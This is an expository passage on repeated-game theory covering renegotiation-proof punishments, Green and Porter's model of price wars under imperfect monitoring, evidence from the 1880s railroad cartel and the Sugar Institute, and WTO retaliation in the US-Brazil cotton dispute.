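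Less patient firms can use a harsher version, in which the innocent firm produces 0.6 and earns 0.18, well above its cartel profit. The cheater could earn only 0.0225 by refusing. The innocent firm would earn more in that period by cutting back to 0.45, but it would then have to do penance itself. This plan sustains the full cartel at any δ of at least 2/9 (about 0.22). The symmetric price war requires about 0.28, so in this case firms lose nothing by giving up a price war they could not be trusted to fight.

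Renegotiation limits how unequally the firms can divide the profit. Without it, patient firms could sustain any division that gives each of them something. Farrell and Maskin show, for a similar duopoly with no production costs, that each firm must get more than 1/9 of the joint profit. A firm with a very small share has little to lose, so its rival can deter it from cheating only by producing a lot. But the rival must earn at least its own very large share while punishing. If it produces a third more than the monopoly output, it earns 8/9 of the monopoly profit, and the cheater can still earn 1/9. Beyond that point, the rival would rather return to the agreement than punish. To also keep joint profit at its maximum during the punishment, each firm must get more than 1/4.

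### Firms that can undercut each other

Penance is harder to arrange when firms compete on price. Suppose firm 2 punishes firm 1 by charging a fixed price and taking the whole market. Firm 1 can undercut that price slightly and take the market itself, so its best deviation payoff is about as large as firm 2's profit from punishing. To meet both of Farrell and Maskin's conditions, firm 1 must then earn more than firm 2 under the agreement. Punishing firm 2 requires firm 2 to earn more than firm 1, so the firms cannot sustain any profit with fixed prices.

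The firms can do better if the punisher draws its price at random from a range at or below the monopoly price, because the cheater then doesn't know what price to undercut. With the best such lottery, the firms can share the monopoly profit as long as each gets more than about 0.318 of it. Two firms could therefore split it equally, but not 70 to 30.

This result relies on Farrell and Maskin's assumption that players can check afterwards how an opponent randomised. *Contestable Norms* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2018) explains that if players see only the action taken, later play must depend on that action to keep the punisher willing to randomise. Some continuations may then be better for both players than others, which weak renegotiation-proofness forbids. In one of the paper's examples, every efficient weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium disappears when randomisation is private, and the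 players can only repeat an inefficient equilibrium of the stage game.

In some games, even observable randomisation does not help. Farrell and Maskin use a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win gives a player 1 and a loss or tie gives 0. Players average 1/3 each if they play at random, and would average 1/2 if they took turns winning. Whatever a punisher earns, the offender can earn at least as much by choosing the best reply, so no penance is possible and the players are left with 1/3. Such games are rare, however. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, prove that almost every two-player game has an efficient equilibrium that is weakly renegotiation-proof if the players are patient enough.

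### Comparing an equilibrium with others

Defecting forever is weakly renegotiation-proof, although both players would gain by switching to cooperation backed by penance. To exclude such cases, Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium *strongly renegotiation-proof* if it is weakly renegotiation-proof and none of its continuations is worse for both players than another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium.

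Penance in the prisoner's dilemma meets this standard because no feasible plan is better for both players. In Farrell and Maskin's quantity duopoly, very patient firms can meet the standard if each gets between 1/4 and 3/4 of the joint profit.

A punishment can be wasteful and still meet the standard. In another of their examples, two firms should take turns running a large advertising campaign, since a firm that runs one alone earns 3 and its rival earns 0, while if both run one at once, each earns only 1. A firm can also run "dirty" advertisements, which have no effect unless its rival is running a large campaign, in which case the dirty advertiser earns 2 and the rival loses 2. As penance, a cheater runs a large campaign while the victim attacks it with dirty advertisements. The firms then move to an arrangement that gives the victim an average of 2 and the cheater 1. The attack reduces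 the firms' joint payoff from 3 to 0, but the victim has nothing to gain by agreeing to a different plan, because no weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium gives it more than 2.

Some games have no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Farrell and Maskin report that the price-setting duopoly is one of them when the firms are very patient. The punisher must sometimes charge less than the monopoly price to make undercutting risky, which wastes part of the profit. Baliga and Evans (2000) explain in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments* that no such equilibrium exists when every efficient arrangement needs punishments that leave both players worse off than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium would. They find that payments between the players can solve the problem.

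Players in such a game could presumably agree on something. Farrell and Maskin concede that the stronger standard may be too demanding, because players might reject an equilibrium in favour of one that they would not carry out either. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray, who independently developed weak renegotiation-proofness under the name *internal consistency*, addressed this by allowing counter-objections. In their theory, players can keep to a set of equilibria even if another set contains something better for both, provided that a chain of further improvements leads from the other set back to theirs. A set with this property always exists, but at some intermediate discount factors the theory allows only cyclic behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma. Farrell and Maskin doubt that the prospect of a counter-objection would deter players from switching to an alternative that passed the same test.

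With three or more players, some of them might also renegotiate without the rest, so Farrell and Maskin hesitate to apply their definitions to larger groups. Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, study groups in which many partners punish someone who cheats on one of them. They find that renegotiation does not weaken enforcement if everyone can see what everyone does. For groups in which players see only part of what happens, the paper considers renegotiation between pairs of players. This does not weaken enforcement either when one central player deals with many others who can communicate with each other.

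### How much the past can matter

Both sides of the dispute so far assume that players will not follow a plan if they could all do better under another they regard as credible. But any threat in a repeated game requires players to let the past influence their behaviour, since the game that remains after a defection is the same as the one before it. Farrell and Maskin acknowledge that players could not cooperate if the past could not matter at all. They allow it to determine which player a continuation favours, but not to lead the players into one that is worse for both.

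Pearce took a different view in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria* (1987), arguing that what players expect, and which statements they find credible, must depend on what has happened. Suppose one player has just defected and now proposes that both go back to cooperating. The new agreement would need a threat to enforce it, but by accepting, the players would show that they don't carry out such threats. It would be odd for them to rely on the same kind of punishment later.

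Pearce therefore allowed an equilibrium to contain punishments that are bad for everyone, provided that no alternative has a milder worst punishment. He, Abreu and Stacchetti later developed this approach for symmetric games. In the prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.8, cooperation requires a punishment payoff of at most 1.75. A player who faces exactly 1.75 has no good objection, because every plan for renewed cooperation needs a threat at least as severe. Players can achieve 1.75 by defecting together for one period and then holding a lottery that restores cooperation with probability 3/4 and otherwise repeats the punishment. Grim trigger fails this test because its punishment payoff of 1 is lower than necessary.

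One period of penance also fails this test, since the offender gets only 1.6. The two approaches therefore lead to opposite punishments for the same game. Under Farrell and Maskin's approach, the players would cancel the mutual defection because both dislike it. Under Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's standard, the offender could refuse penance by pointing to an arrangement in which nobody ever has to accept so little.

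Their standard can also restrict cooperation. In the cartel at δ = 0.5, the full monopoly profit requires a punishment payoff of at most 0.0886. If the firms raised their quotas from 0.225 to about 0.265, a punishment payoff of 0.0953 would be enough. A firm facing the harsher punishment could then demand a move to the looser cartel, in which each firm earns 0.0981 instead of 0.10125. According to Farrell and Maskin's account of Pearce's work, the loss from this restriction disappears for very patient players.

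Aramendia and Wen (2014), in *Justifiable punishments in repeated games*, consider a punishment justifiable if the deviation was bad for the other player or if the punishment is good for that player. Penance meets the second condition.

Other theorists have treated the original plan as a social norm that still applies even after the players agree to abandon it. Peter DeMarzo assumed that any player can insist at any time on returning to the norm. The players can then cancel a punishment only if none of them will later want to return to the norm. He found that, in a class of two-player games, patient players could again sustain everything the folk theorem allows.

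Geir Asheim used a similar assumption to explain why players might refuse an apparently attractive offer of forgiveness. Suppose the firms in the cartel are supposed to fight a price war but agree to return to their quotas instead. One firm could then exceed its quota, earn 0.1139, and insist on the norm again. Under the norm, both firms should have been flooding the market, so both deviated in the same period. Since simultaneous deviations are ignored under the plan, the firm would escape punishment for cheating on the new agreement. A rival that foresees this will not agree to skip the price war.

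Whether credibility is an individual or a joint matter therefore depends on what players would believe after cancelling a punishment. Farrell and Maskin's objection is strong if the players would treat the offence as an isolated lapse. But if they would expect future offences to go unpunished too, they have a reason to accept a punishment that hurts everyone. The payoffs of the stage game do not determine which belief they would hold.

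### Negotiation as part of the game

These definitions do not specify who makes an offer or what happens if the other player rejects it. Miller and Watson (2013), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining*, include a round of bargaining in every period, in a model that also allows payments. The players always reach the best agreement available to them, but they can support good play under agreement with the threat of playing badly until the next round if they fail to agree. An earlier version, *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, compares this to workers striking, or firms locking workers out, while negotiations are stuck. Miller and Watson argue that renegotiation-proofness amounts to assuming that players would behave the same way whether or not they agreed.

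Miller and Watson assume that play after a disagreement does not depend on how the talks broke down. Safronov and Strulovici drop this assumption, which allows inefficient arrangements to survive even when players often have the chance to replace them. In their example, Ann and Bob are stuck with a payoff of 0.5 each, and Ann could propose a plan that would give each of them 1. If rejecting the plan leads to a continuation that pays Bob 2 and Ann 0, Bob will reject it. Ann therefore does not propose the plan, and Bob makes no proposal for the same reason. A punishment that both players dislike can survive in this way if they treat anyone who suggests ending it as an offender.

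In their model, one player may get a chance at the end of a period to propose a new plan, and the players carry out the first new plan that both accept. The results depend on how far the players' interests conflict. When proposals are very frequent, the lowest payoff that player 1 can be left with is the one player 1 gets in player 2's best outcome among those that give both players at least the minmax. Player 2's limit is defined the same way. Very patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above both limits.

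In the prisoner's dilemma, player 2's best outcome of this kind gives a payoff of 2.5 and leaves player 1 with the minmax payoff of 1, so the limit is no higher than in the folk theorem. An earlier version, Safronov and Strulovici's *From self-enforcing agreements to self-sustaining norms* (2017), likewise concludes that renegotiation has no effect on the folk theorem in this game.

The result is very different in Fudenberg and Maskin's game, where mutual C gives both players their highest payoff of 1. Nobody can reward a player for rejecting a proposal to play C, since no outcome gives a higher payoff. If the players have on average q chances to make a proposal in every 1/(1 − δ) periods, neither player's average payoff can be less than q/(2 + q) as δ approaches 1. This lower bound is 1/2 when q = 2 and 0.9 when q = 18. When proposals are very frequent, the players can sustain only mutual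 C, and not the low payoffs that Fudenberg and Maskin supported with mutual punishment.

Letting players talk does not by itself change which payoffs are possible, because players can ignore what others say. Safronov and Strulovici get their results by assuming that players carry out proposals they have accepted. *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts* (Miller and Watson, 2023) makes a related criticism of earlier models, in which features that seem to give one side more bargaining power often leave the set of equilibrium payoffs unchanged. The predictions then depend on which equilibrium the theorist selects.

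*Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov, 2025) summarises a newer model by Safronov and Strulovici that makes a stronger assumption than their earlier one and gives a sharper prediction. Players return to efficient cooperation whenever they have a chance to talk, and they talk as often as they can without making cheating worthwhile. In a price-setting cartel, this leads to the shortest effective price war. A shorter war is a weaker threat, so each firm needs a larger share of the cartel's profit to keep it from cheating. At the shortest length that deters cheating, the shares the firms need add up to exactly the whole profit, so there is only one way to divide it.

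Each firm's share is then proportional to what it could gain by cheating. A firm might invest in cheaper production partly because this would make cheating more profitable and so entitle it to more of the cartel's profit. By the same logic, a partner in a joint project could lose by lowering its cost of contributing, because shirking would then save it less and its share would fall. The prediction applies only to two-player games in which the players do not randomise during punishments and need a wasteful punishment to sustain cooperation. This excludes the prisoner's dilemma, where penance is enough.

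## Railroad price wars, where cheating cannot be seen

A cartel can fight a price war or demand penance only if its members know that somebody has cheated. Often they don't know, because a rival's secret discount can reduce a firm's sales just as a fall in demand would. A firm that acts on suspicion will sometimes punish the innocent, but it may never punish anyone if it waits for proof. The Joint Executive Committee, an American railroad cartel of the 1880s, faced this problem, and economists have used its records to study how such cartels punish.

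### A legal cartel with secret discounts

The committee set official rates and market shares for freight, mostly grain, travelling from Chicago to the Atlantic coast, which was legal at the time. In a lecture at MIT, Ellison (2022) describes how it worked. The members included the New York Central, the Pennsylvania and the Baltimore and Ohio railroads. Each had spent enormous sums on track but could carry an extra load cheaply, so competition tended to push rates too low to pay for the track. The railroads therefore hired Albert Fink, the leading cartel consultant of the day, who told them each week what to charge.

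Fink's employees counted the cars that left Chicago, so the members knew how much grain each railroad carried. They did not know what shippers actually paid, since any railroad could secretly offer a discount. If a railroad carried an unusually large amount of grain in a week, it might have been cheating, or shippers might have had more grain to send along its route.

Rates sometimes collapsed. Before the first price war in the data, the official rate was between 30 and 40 cents per hundred pounds. It then fell from 35 cents to 16 within a week, far too quickly for a change in costs to explain. Ellison thinks the railroads were losing money when the rate later reached about 12 cents. Eventually the rate jumped back up. The cartel went through 8 to 11 such episodes in a little over six years.

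### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that price wars can be part of a cartel that is working as intended. Economists had previously regarded them as failed attempts to collude.

The firms in their model choose their outputs in each period and cannot see one another's choices. They see only the market price, which depends on total output and on random changes in demand. As long as the price stays above a fixed *trigger price*, the firms restrict their output. If it falls below, they all produce the stage-game equilibrium quantities for T periods and then go back to restricting output. (In Green and Porter's own notation, this phase lasts T − 1 periods.)

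A firm that exceeds its quota earns more today but makes the price more likely to fall below the trigger. If this risk is large enough, no firm cheats. Weak demand still sometimes pushes the price below the trigger, and the firms then punish one another even though they all know that nobody cheated.

No single firm can gain by refusing to take part in the punishment, because it is Nash reversion for a fixed time. But the firms would all gain if they all ignored the low price. Green and Porter reply that the firms understand why they must not, because cheating would be profitable if low prices had no consequences. Farrell and Maskin's objection to wasteful punishments is especially strong here, since the firms know that nobody cheated.

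The model applies to a stable industry in which firms choose only how much to produce, know one another's costs, and watch a public signal that reveals cheating imperfectly. Green and Porter thought the railroads met these conditions quite well. The railroads could see quantities but not prices, while the model's firms see the price but not quantities. In both cases, chance can produce the same signal as cheating.

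### What a false alarm costs

The prisoner's dilemma shows how punishing by mistake affects the players. Suppose they cannot see each other's actions. After each period, both see a public signal, which is bad with probability α if both cooperated and with a higher probability β if one of them defected. The payoffs in the matrix are now averages, so a player cannot infer the other's action from a single period's payoff. After a bad signal, both defect for T periods and then cooperate again.

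Let v be a player's one-period payoff from mutual cooperation, g the gain from cheating and N the payoff in the stage game's equilibrium. V is the average payoff from a period of cooperation onwards, including any later punishments. The punishment payoff is

P = (1 − δᵀ)N + δᵀV,

so a punishment lowers a player's average payoff by V − P = (1 − δᵀ)(V − N).

Cheating brings g today, which is worth (1 − δ)g in average terms. It also raises the chance that a punishment starts tomorrow by β − α. The threat therefore deters cheating if

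**(1 − δ)g ≤ δ(β − α)(1 − δᵀ)(V − N).**

If players could see everything, α would be 0 and V would equal v, however long the punishment. But when honest players sometimes get a bad signal, a longer punishment lowers V. Since V = (1 − δ)v + δ[(1 − α)V + αP],

V = N + (1 − δ)(v − N)/[(1 − δ) + δα(1 − δᵀ)].

In the dilemma, v is 2, and N and g are both 1. Let δ be 0.9, α 0.1 and β 0.5. A cheater then gains 0.1 in average terms, which the expected loss must at least equal:

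| Length of punishment | V | Expected loss from cheating | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 periods | 1.76 | 0.095 | No |
| 5 periods | 1.73 | 0.108 | Yes |
| 10 periods | 1.63 | 0.148 | Yes |
| Forever | 1.53 | 0.189 | Yes |

The shortest punishment that deters cheating lasts five periods. Cooperation then lasts ten periods on average before a bad signal ends it, so the players spend a third of their time punishing each other even though no one has cheated. Grim trigger also deters cheating, but the first bad signal ends cooperation permanently.

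Greater patience does not remove this loss. To deter cheating, a punishment must lower a player's payoff by at least g/(β − α), or 2.5 in present value. Honest players have a 10 percent chance of being punished in every period, which lowers their payoff by 0.25 on average, so V cannot exceed 1.75 at any discount factor. If β were less than twice α, these players could not cooperate at all, because they would lose more from the punishments needed to deter cheating than they would gain from cooperating.

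Firms can reduce the waste from price wars by aiming for less than the monopoly profit. Green and Porter note that a cartel may do best to produce somewhat more than the monopoly quantity in normal periods. Ellison explains that a small cut from the monopoly price hardly changes profits but makes cheating less tempting. The firms then need fewer or shorter price wars.

### Harsher punishments, used less often

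A longer punishment is wasteful when the trigger stays the same. In 1986, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti considered cartels that can also choose the trigger. These cartels may do best with the harshest credible punishment, used only after signals that are very unlikely unless somebody has cheated.

In the dilemma, suppose the signal is a number that follows a bell curve, and a defection lowers its average by 1.28 standard deviations. If the players punish whenever the number is at least 1.28 standard deviations below its normal average, α is 10 percent and β is 50 percent, as before. They can instead wait for a lower number:

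| α | β | Punishment | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5 periods | 1.73 |
| 5% | 36% | 6 periods | 1.83 |
| 2% | 22% | 10 periods | 1.90 |
| 1% | 15% | 20 periods | 1.93 |
| 0.77% | 12.7% | Forever | 1.94 |

In the last row, the players use grim trigger and are better off than with any of the shorter punishments. A signal bad enough to trigger punishment is about 16 times as likely after a defection as after cooperation, compared with five times in the first row. If the players made the trigger much rarer, even permanent defection would no longer deter cheating.

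Pearce made the same point in 1992, in a passage quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010). A milder punishment requires a larger set of trigger signals, and a larger set separates good from bad behaviour less well. In the best symmetric plan for a cartel, the firms therefore produce only two quantities, the first-period output of their best equilibrium and that of their worst. The signal after each period determines which one they produce next.

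Whether severe punishment is wasteful thus depends on how well the players can tell cheating from bad luck. Severe punishment works better in the example because the bell curve has a thin lower tail, where very low signals are strong evidence of cheating. If the players could see only whether the signal was good or bad, they could not choose a more reliable trigger, and they would do better with a shorter punishment.

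### Finding the price wars in the data

In *A Study of Cartel Stability* (1983), Porter used weekly data from the railroad cartel to test whether its members switched between collusion and competition. The data cover 328 weeks, from January 1880 to April 1886, and include the official rate and the amount of grain shipped.

Porter estimated two equations together. In simplified form, they are

log(quantity) = a − e × log(price) − b × L

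log(price) = c + m × log(quantity) + k × I,

each with a random error. L is 1 when the Great Lakes are open to ships, which carried grain more cheaply than the railroads. I is 1 when the railroads collude. The opening of the lakes takes traffic away from the railroads without directly changing how they set prices, so it helps to identify the pricing equation. A switch from collusion to a price war changes the rate without directly changing what shippers want to send, and so it helps to identify demand.

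Nobody recorded for certain when the railroads were colluding, so Porter first used press reports of price wars. He then treated I as unknown and estimated a *switching regression*, which assumes that each week's price follows one of two equations. The method finds the pair of equations that best fits the data and the probability that each week belongs to one or the other.

Rates were about 46 percent higher during collusion than during price wars when press reports are used to date the two. According to Ellison's lecture, using the estimated periods instead raises the difference to about 72 percent, and the share of the variation in rates that the pricing equation explains from 32 to 86 percent. Grain cost about 28 cents per hundred pounds to ship in the collusive weeks and 16 cents in the others. Porter rejected the hypothesis that prices moved only because of changes in demand and costs,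 with no switches between collusion and price wars.

A later source supports Porter's dating of the price wars. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, used an 1893 Senate report to identify the weeks in which the cartel kept to the recommended rate. They counted 251 such weeks, compared with 246 collusive weeks by Porter's method and 203 in the press-based series. The pricing equation also explained roughly twice as much of the variation in rates with the Senate report as with the press-based series.

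The railroads' prices switched between two levels, but a cartel that kept collapsing and reforming could produce the same pattern. Testing Green and Porter's theory therefore requires knowing what happened just before the price wars.

### What set off the price wars

Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, looked for these triggers. Porter's method had treated the cartel's state each week as independent of the week before. Ellison let it depend on the previous week and on signs of possible cheating, such as an unusually large or small market share for one railroad, or unusually high total shipments at the official rate. High shipments are suspicious because secret discounts would attract more grain.

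The estimated chance that collusion would continue for another week was about 97 percent, and the chance that a price war would end in a given week was about 7 percent. Collusion therefore lasted about 38 weeks on average and a price war about 14. Green and Porter's paper has a similar example, based roughly on Porter's estimates, in which a ten-week price war begins about once a year.

Ellison also accounted for the tendency of high demand in one week to continue into the next, which changed the estimate of how strongly shippers respond to price. In Porter's results, a 1 percent rise in the rate reduces shipments by only about 0.8 percent. That is puzzling, because a cartel could earn more by raising its rate when shipments fall this little. Ellison's estimate is about 1.8 percent, which removes the puzzle.

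The two sets of estimates also differ on how well the cartel worked. Economists can measure this with θ, which is 0 if firms charge their marginal cost (the cost of carrying one more unit) and 1 if they charge the monopoly price. If price wars brought the rate down to marginal cost, Porter's estimates imply a θ of about 0.34 during collusion. Ellison's is about 0.85, close to full monopoly pricing.

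Ellison found some support for Green and Porter's theory. Price wars seemed more likely to begin after one railroad had an unusually large market share or after total shipments had been unusually high. But the statistical evidence for these triggers was weak, and they would not have deterred cheating. A railroad that cut its rate would have won a lot of business while raising the chance of a price war by only a few percentage points, so β − α was too small to satisfy the incentive condition.

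Fink may have been too reluctant to start price wars, and the railroads may have cheated. Ellison found suggestive evidence for this in periods when demand was suspiciously high. Fink may instead have used a better signal that is missing from the data. The records also contain the official rates, not the ones shippers paid, so a price war may have begun a week before it appears in them, which would hide its cause. These explanations are hard to tell apart with only about ten price wars to study.

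In Green and Porter's equilibrium, nobody cheats, so the evidence of secret discounts counts against a strict version of their theory. Mariuzzo and Walsh offer more support for the theory. They compared New York corn prices with the prices implied by futures markets a week earlier. An unexpected rise of one standard deviation made the cartel more than 3 percentage points less likely to be stable the next week, and more than 15 points less likely in the long run. Market shares had no clear effect. On their account, each railroad saw that demand had boomed but had not gained as much as it should have, and may have suspected the others of cheating.

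Since the railroads did not cause these shocks, the finding suggests that the cartel punished innocent members, as the model predicts. It does not show that cheating would have made punishment much more likely. A cartel that started price wars at random would also punish innocent members, but it would not deter anyone from cheating.

Debt may also have contributed. *The JEC Revisited* compares the railroads, which had borrowed heavily, with express companies, which were all net lenders and whose cartel did not break down in the same period. The paper argues that heavily indebted firms are less likely to maintain a stable cartel. But the two industries may have differed in other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't show that debt caused the price wars.

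### Making cheating easier to see

Firms can avoid some costly punishments by choosing arrangements that are easier to monitor. *Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2002) models firms that see one another's prices but not one another's costs, which change from period to period. The firms would like whichever has the lowest cost to make the sale. But if a firm may charge less whenever its costs are low, it has a reason to pretend its costs are low, and the others may need price wars to deter it.

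Athey and colleagues show that, among plans that treat all firms alike, patient firms often do best by all charging the same fixed price regardless of cost. Sales then sometimes go to a firm with high costs, but any price cut is clearly a violation. Unlike Green and Porter's cartel, these firms need no price wars in equilibrium.

American sugar refiners used a similar idea. In December 1927, fourteen firms with nearly all of the country's cane sugar refining capacity formed the Sugar Institute, which lasted until the Supreme Court ruled its practices illegal in 1936. Genesove and Mullin (2001) studied its methods in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, using notes that a refinery executive took at its meetings.

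The institute required refiners to announce their prices publicly, but it did not fix those prices directly. It also banned many practices that could hide a discount, such as selling good sugar as damaged, giving a favoured customer longer to pay, or covering some of the customer's storage costs. Such favours were easier to detect when everyone's terms were the same. To make terms uniform, the refiners gave up some efficient arrangements, including long-term contracts and cheaper shipping.

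The refiners also investigated before they punished. At one meeting, a refiner accused another of secretly cutting its price by loading barges free of charge, and the two argued over what the contract term "free on board" meant. In another case, an investigator produced an invoice that seemed to prove a forbidden sale but turned out to be part of the refiner's normal bookkeeping. The institute told its members about the mistake, and nobody started a price war.

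If an inquiry of this kind exposed four out of five false alarms in the dilemma and always confirmed real cheating, α would fall from 10 to 2 percent while β stayed at 50 percent. Three periods of punishment would then be enough to deter cheating, and V would rise from 1.73 to 1.95, which is more than the players could get from permanent punishment with the rarest workable trigger. Better information can therefore make punishments both milder and more effective.

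Genesove and Mullin found that sugar refiners did cheat, and that the others usually responded mildly. A refiner caught in a single violation typically confessed, made excuses or blamed its broker, then stopped. If it continued, or broke the rules openly, the others did the same. When one lowered its freight charges, the others lowered theirs to the same level but didn't cut the price of sugar. Widespread cheating led to threats to abandon the rules altogether only in the South, at the edge of the market.

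Abreu's simple penal codes assume that everyone sees exactly what the others did. Among the refiners, however, an apparent offence could be an honest misunderstanding, and a broker could break the rules without the refiner's knowledge. Genesove and Mullin attribute the limited retaliation partly to the refiners' contracts with these brokers.

The cartel raised its profits even though its limited retaliation did not deter all cheating. When the institute began, the gap between the price of refined sugar and the cost of the raw sugar in it rose by about 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds. This more than doubled the refiners' markup over marginal cost as a share of the price.

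### Statistical tests as triggers

The refiners judged evidence case by case. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) uses formal statistical tests instead. In its model, players agree to randomise between actions with certain probabilities. Everyone sees the actions but not the probabilities behind them, so no single action proves that a player broke the agreement. The players keep testing whether past actions fit the agreed probabilities, and they switch to permanent punishment once the evidence against someone is strong enough. Anti-doping authorities similarly track an athlete's blood values over time and impose sanctions if natural variation becomes an unlikely explanation.

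Permanent punishments are risky when a group tests for cheating repeatedly. If each test has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, an honest group has a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent tests. If the game never ends, the group is certain to punish an innocent player eventually.

One of the paper's methods limits this risk for the whole game using an *e-process*, a running score of the evidence against a player. If the player is honest, the score's expected value never exceeds 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

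Suppose a player should choose heads or tails with equal probability, and the others suspect a bias towards heads. They can start a score at 1, multiply it by 1.2 after every heads and by 0.8 after every tails, and punish the player when it reaches 20. If the player chooses heads 60 percent of the time, the score takes roughly 150 periods to reach 20. At δ = 0.99, a loss 150 periods away counts for about 22 percent as much as the same loss today, so the test is useful mainly against small deviations by very patient players.

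A cheater can also exploit this score by playing honestly first. During 100 periods of honest play, the score typically falls to about 0.13. If the player then starts to favour heads, the score takes about 250 periods to reach 20, instead of 150. Capitaine and colleagues' guarantees for tests of this kind cover only players who deviate in the same way throughout the game. The resulting strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium, but not a subgame-perfect one.

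Their other method divides the game into blocks of fixed length and tests each block separately. Past good behaviour therefore doesn't protect a player, and the threat deters any pattern of deviation. The strategies are also subgame perfect, in a relaxed sense that lets players ignore very unlikely histories. However, this method has no overall limit on false punishments, because every new block brings another chance of a false alarm.

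## Trade retaliation, and fines that depend on it

Like the sugar refiners, the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) investigate before they punish. They have promised one another to limit their tariffs and subsidies, and a government that thinks another has broken a promise can bring a case. But the WTO cannot force a government to obey a ruling. If the loser ignores it, the winner may, as a last resort, withdraw some of its own trade concessions, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's exports. This is punishment through play, and it usually hurts buyers in the country that imposes it.

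### From a ruling to retaliation

Articles 21 and 22 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules set out what happens after a ruling:

1. The losing government gets a reasonable period to comply, normally no more than 15 months.
2. If it does not comply, the winner can ask it to negotiate compensation, which is voluntary.
3. If they have not agreed within 20 days after the period ends, the winner may ask the members for permission to retaliate.
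4. The members grant the request unless they all agree to reject it. The winner is one of them, so it can always prevent a rejection.
5. If the loser objects to the amount, arbitrators settle it. The winner must wait for their decision, which is final.

The winner should first try to retaliate in the sector where the violation occurred, and all goods count as one sector. If that would not be practicable or effective, it may turn to other sectors. If the circumstances are serious enough, it may suspend its obligations under another agreement, such as the one on intellectual property. Retaliation must stop once the loser complies or the two sides settle.

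None of these steps obliges the winner to retaliate, so the threat is credible only if the winner would want to carry it out. A large importer can push down foreign suppliers' prices by taxing their goods, and may profit from the tariff. A small country has little effect on world prices, so its tariff mostly raises costs for its own buyers. It will retaliate only if it expects a later benefit, such as the violator's compliance. Unlike the schemes of Aumann or Fudenberg and Maskin, the rules offer no separate reward for punishing and no penalty for failing to punish.

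### A limit set by the victim's loss

Article 22 requires retaliation to be "equivalent to the level of the nullification or impairment", which means the harm to the winner. Arbitrators typically estimate how much trade the winner has lost and let it block imports of the same value (Grossman and Sykes, 2011, *‘Optimal’ Retaliation in the WTO*).

An optimal penal code threatens the worst credible punishment for every offence, whatever its size. The WTO limits retaliation to the victim's loss, which may be too little to deter. Suppose a subsidy is worth 10 a year to the government that pays it and costs a trading partner 8. If retaliation costs the government 8 a year, it still gains 2 a year for as long as it keeps the subsidy. Grossman and Sykes point out that deterrence requires wiping out the violator's gain, which may be larger than the victim's loss.

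Retaliation within this limit can fail to deter a violation even when the harm exceeds the gain. If the subsidy costs the partner 12 a year, the violator will drop it once retaliation begins, but it keeps the 10 a year it gained during litigation. WTO members may not retaliate for past violations, which has earned the system the nickname "three-year free pass". In Abreu's theory, by contrast, the punishment starts in the period after an offence and restarts after every further offence.

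Retaliation also covers only the harm to the government that brought the case. A subsidy that lowers the world price hurts producers in many countries, so the violator faces retaliation for only part of the harm unless all their governments bring cases. In the contagion and network models, players whom the cheater has not harmed help to punish, whereas WTO members generally leave punishment to the complainant.

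There are good reasons to limit retaliation. Grossman and Sykes note that a damaged reputation may itself deter a government, that arbitrators can make mistakes, and that a threat too costly to carry out is useless. Governments may also honestly disagree about what a treaty requires. As in Green and Porter's cartel, severe punishment is wasteful if it often falls on players who did not mean to cheat.

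The limit makes more sense if retaliation is meant to make governments bear the harm their violations cause, rather than to prevent every violation. Under this theory of *efficient breach*, a government should be free to break a promise if it gains more than its partners lose. Tariffs are a poor way to achieve this because they cost the violator more than they return to the victim. Suppose a violation benefits one government by 6 and costs another 5. A cash payment of 5 would compensate the victim and leave the violator better off by 1. If the victim must instead recover its 5 through tariffs that cost the violator 7, the violator will give up the measure, even though its benefit exceeds the harm.

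Tijmes, in *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations*, finds that WTO arbitrators treat compliance as the general aim of retaliation but give more weight to rebalancing when they set its level. Spamann, in *The Myth of ‘Rebalancing’ Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice*, disputes the common assumption that equivalent retaliation restores a balance between the two sides.

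### The cotton dispute

Brazil, a major cotton exporter, challenged US cotton subsidies in 2002. Grossman and Sykes put US government support at about $3.55 billion a year since 2000, for a crop worth about $4.26 billion. A WTO panel ruled for Brazil in September 2004. The United States repealed one programme, called Step 2, in August 2006 but kept others, and Brazil won a second round of litigation in June 2008.

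Arbitrators announced the permitted retaliation on 31 August 2009. It came to $294.7 million a year using 2006 data, as Raja (2009) reports in *Brazil can retaliate to tune of $294.7 million against US, says WTO*. Brazil had sought $2.68 billion, according to IISD's *WTO gives Brazil the green light to retaliate against U.S. cotton subsidies*. The arbitrators also refused Brazil's request for a one-time $350 million, based on Step 2 payments made after the deadline for ending them. Because the United States had since repealed the programme, Brazil could no longer retaliate for it.

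Part of the award depended on how much the United States spent each year on guarantees for export loans. Using 2008 data, Brazil calculated a much higher total of $829.3 million (Schnepf, 2014, *Status of the WTO Brazil-U.S. Cotton Case*). Brazil had argued that tariffs alone would hurt its own economy more than they hurt US exporters, because its factories relied on American inputs. The arbitrators therefore allowed it to retaliate outside trade in goods once the total passed a threshold. At 2008 levels, Brazil could do so for $268.3 million of the total.

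Suspending American patents and copyrights would have changed Brazil's incentives. A tariff makes foreign inputs more expensive, while ignoring a patent lets local firms copy an invention without paying for it. This punishment may benefit the punisher immediately, as penance does in the prisoner's dilemma, but it could also discourage foreign firms from bringing new technology to the country.

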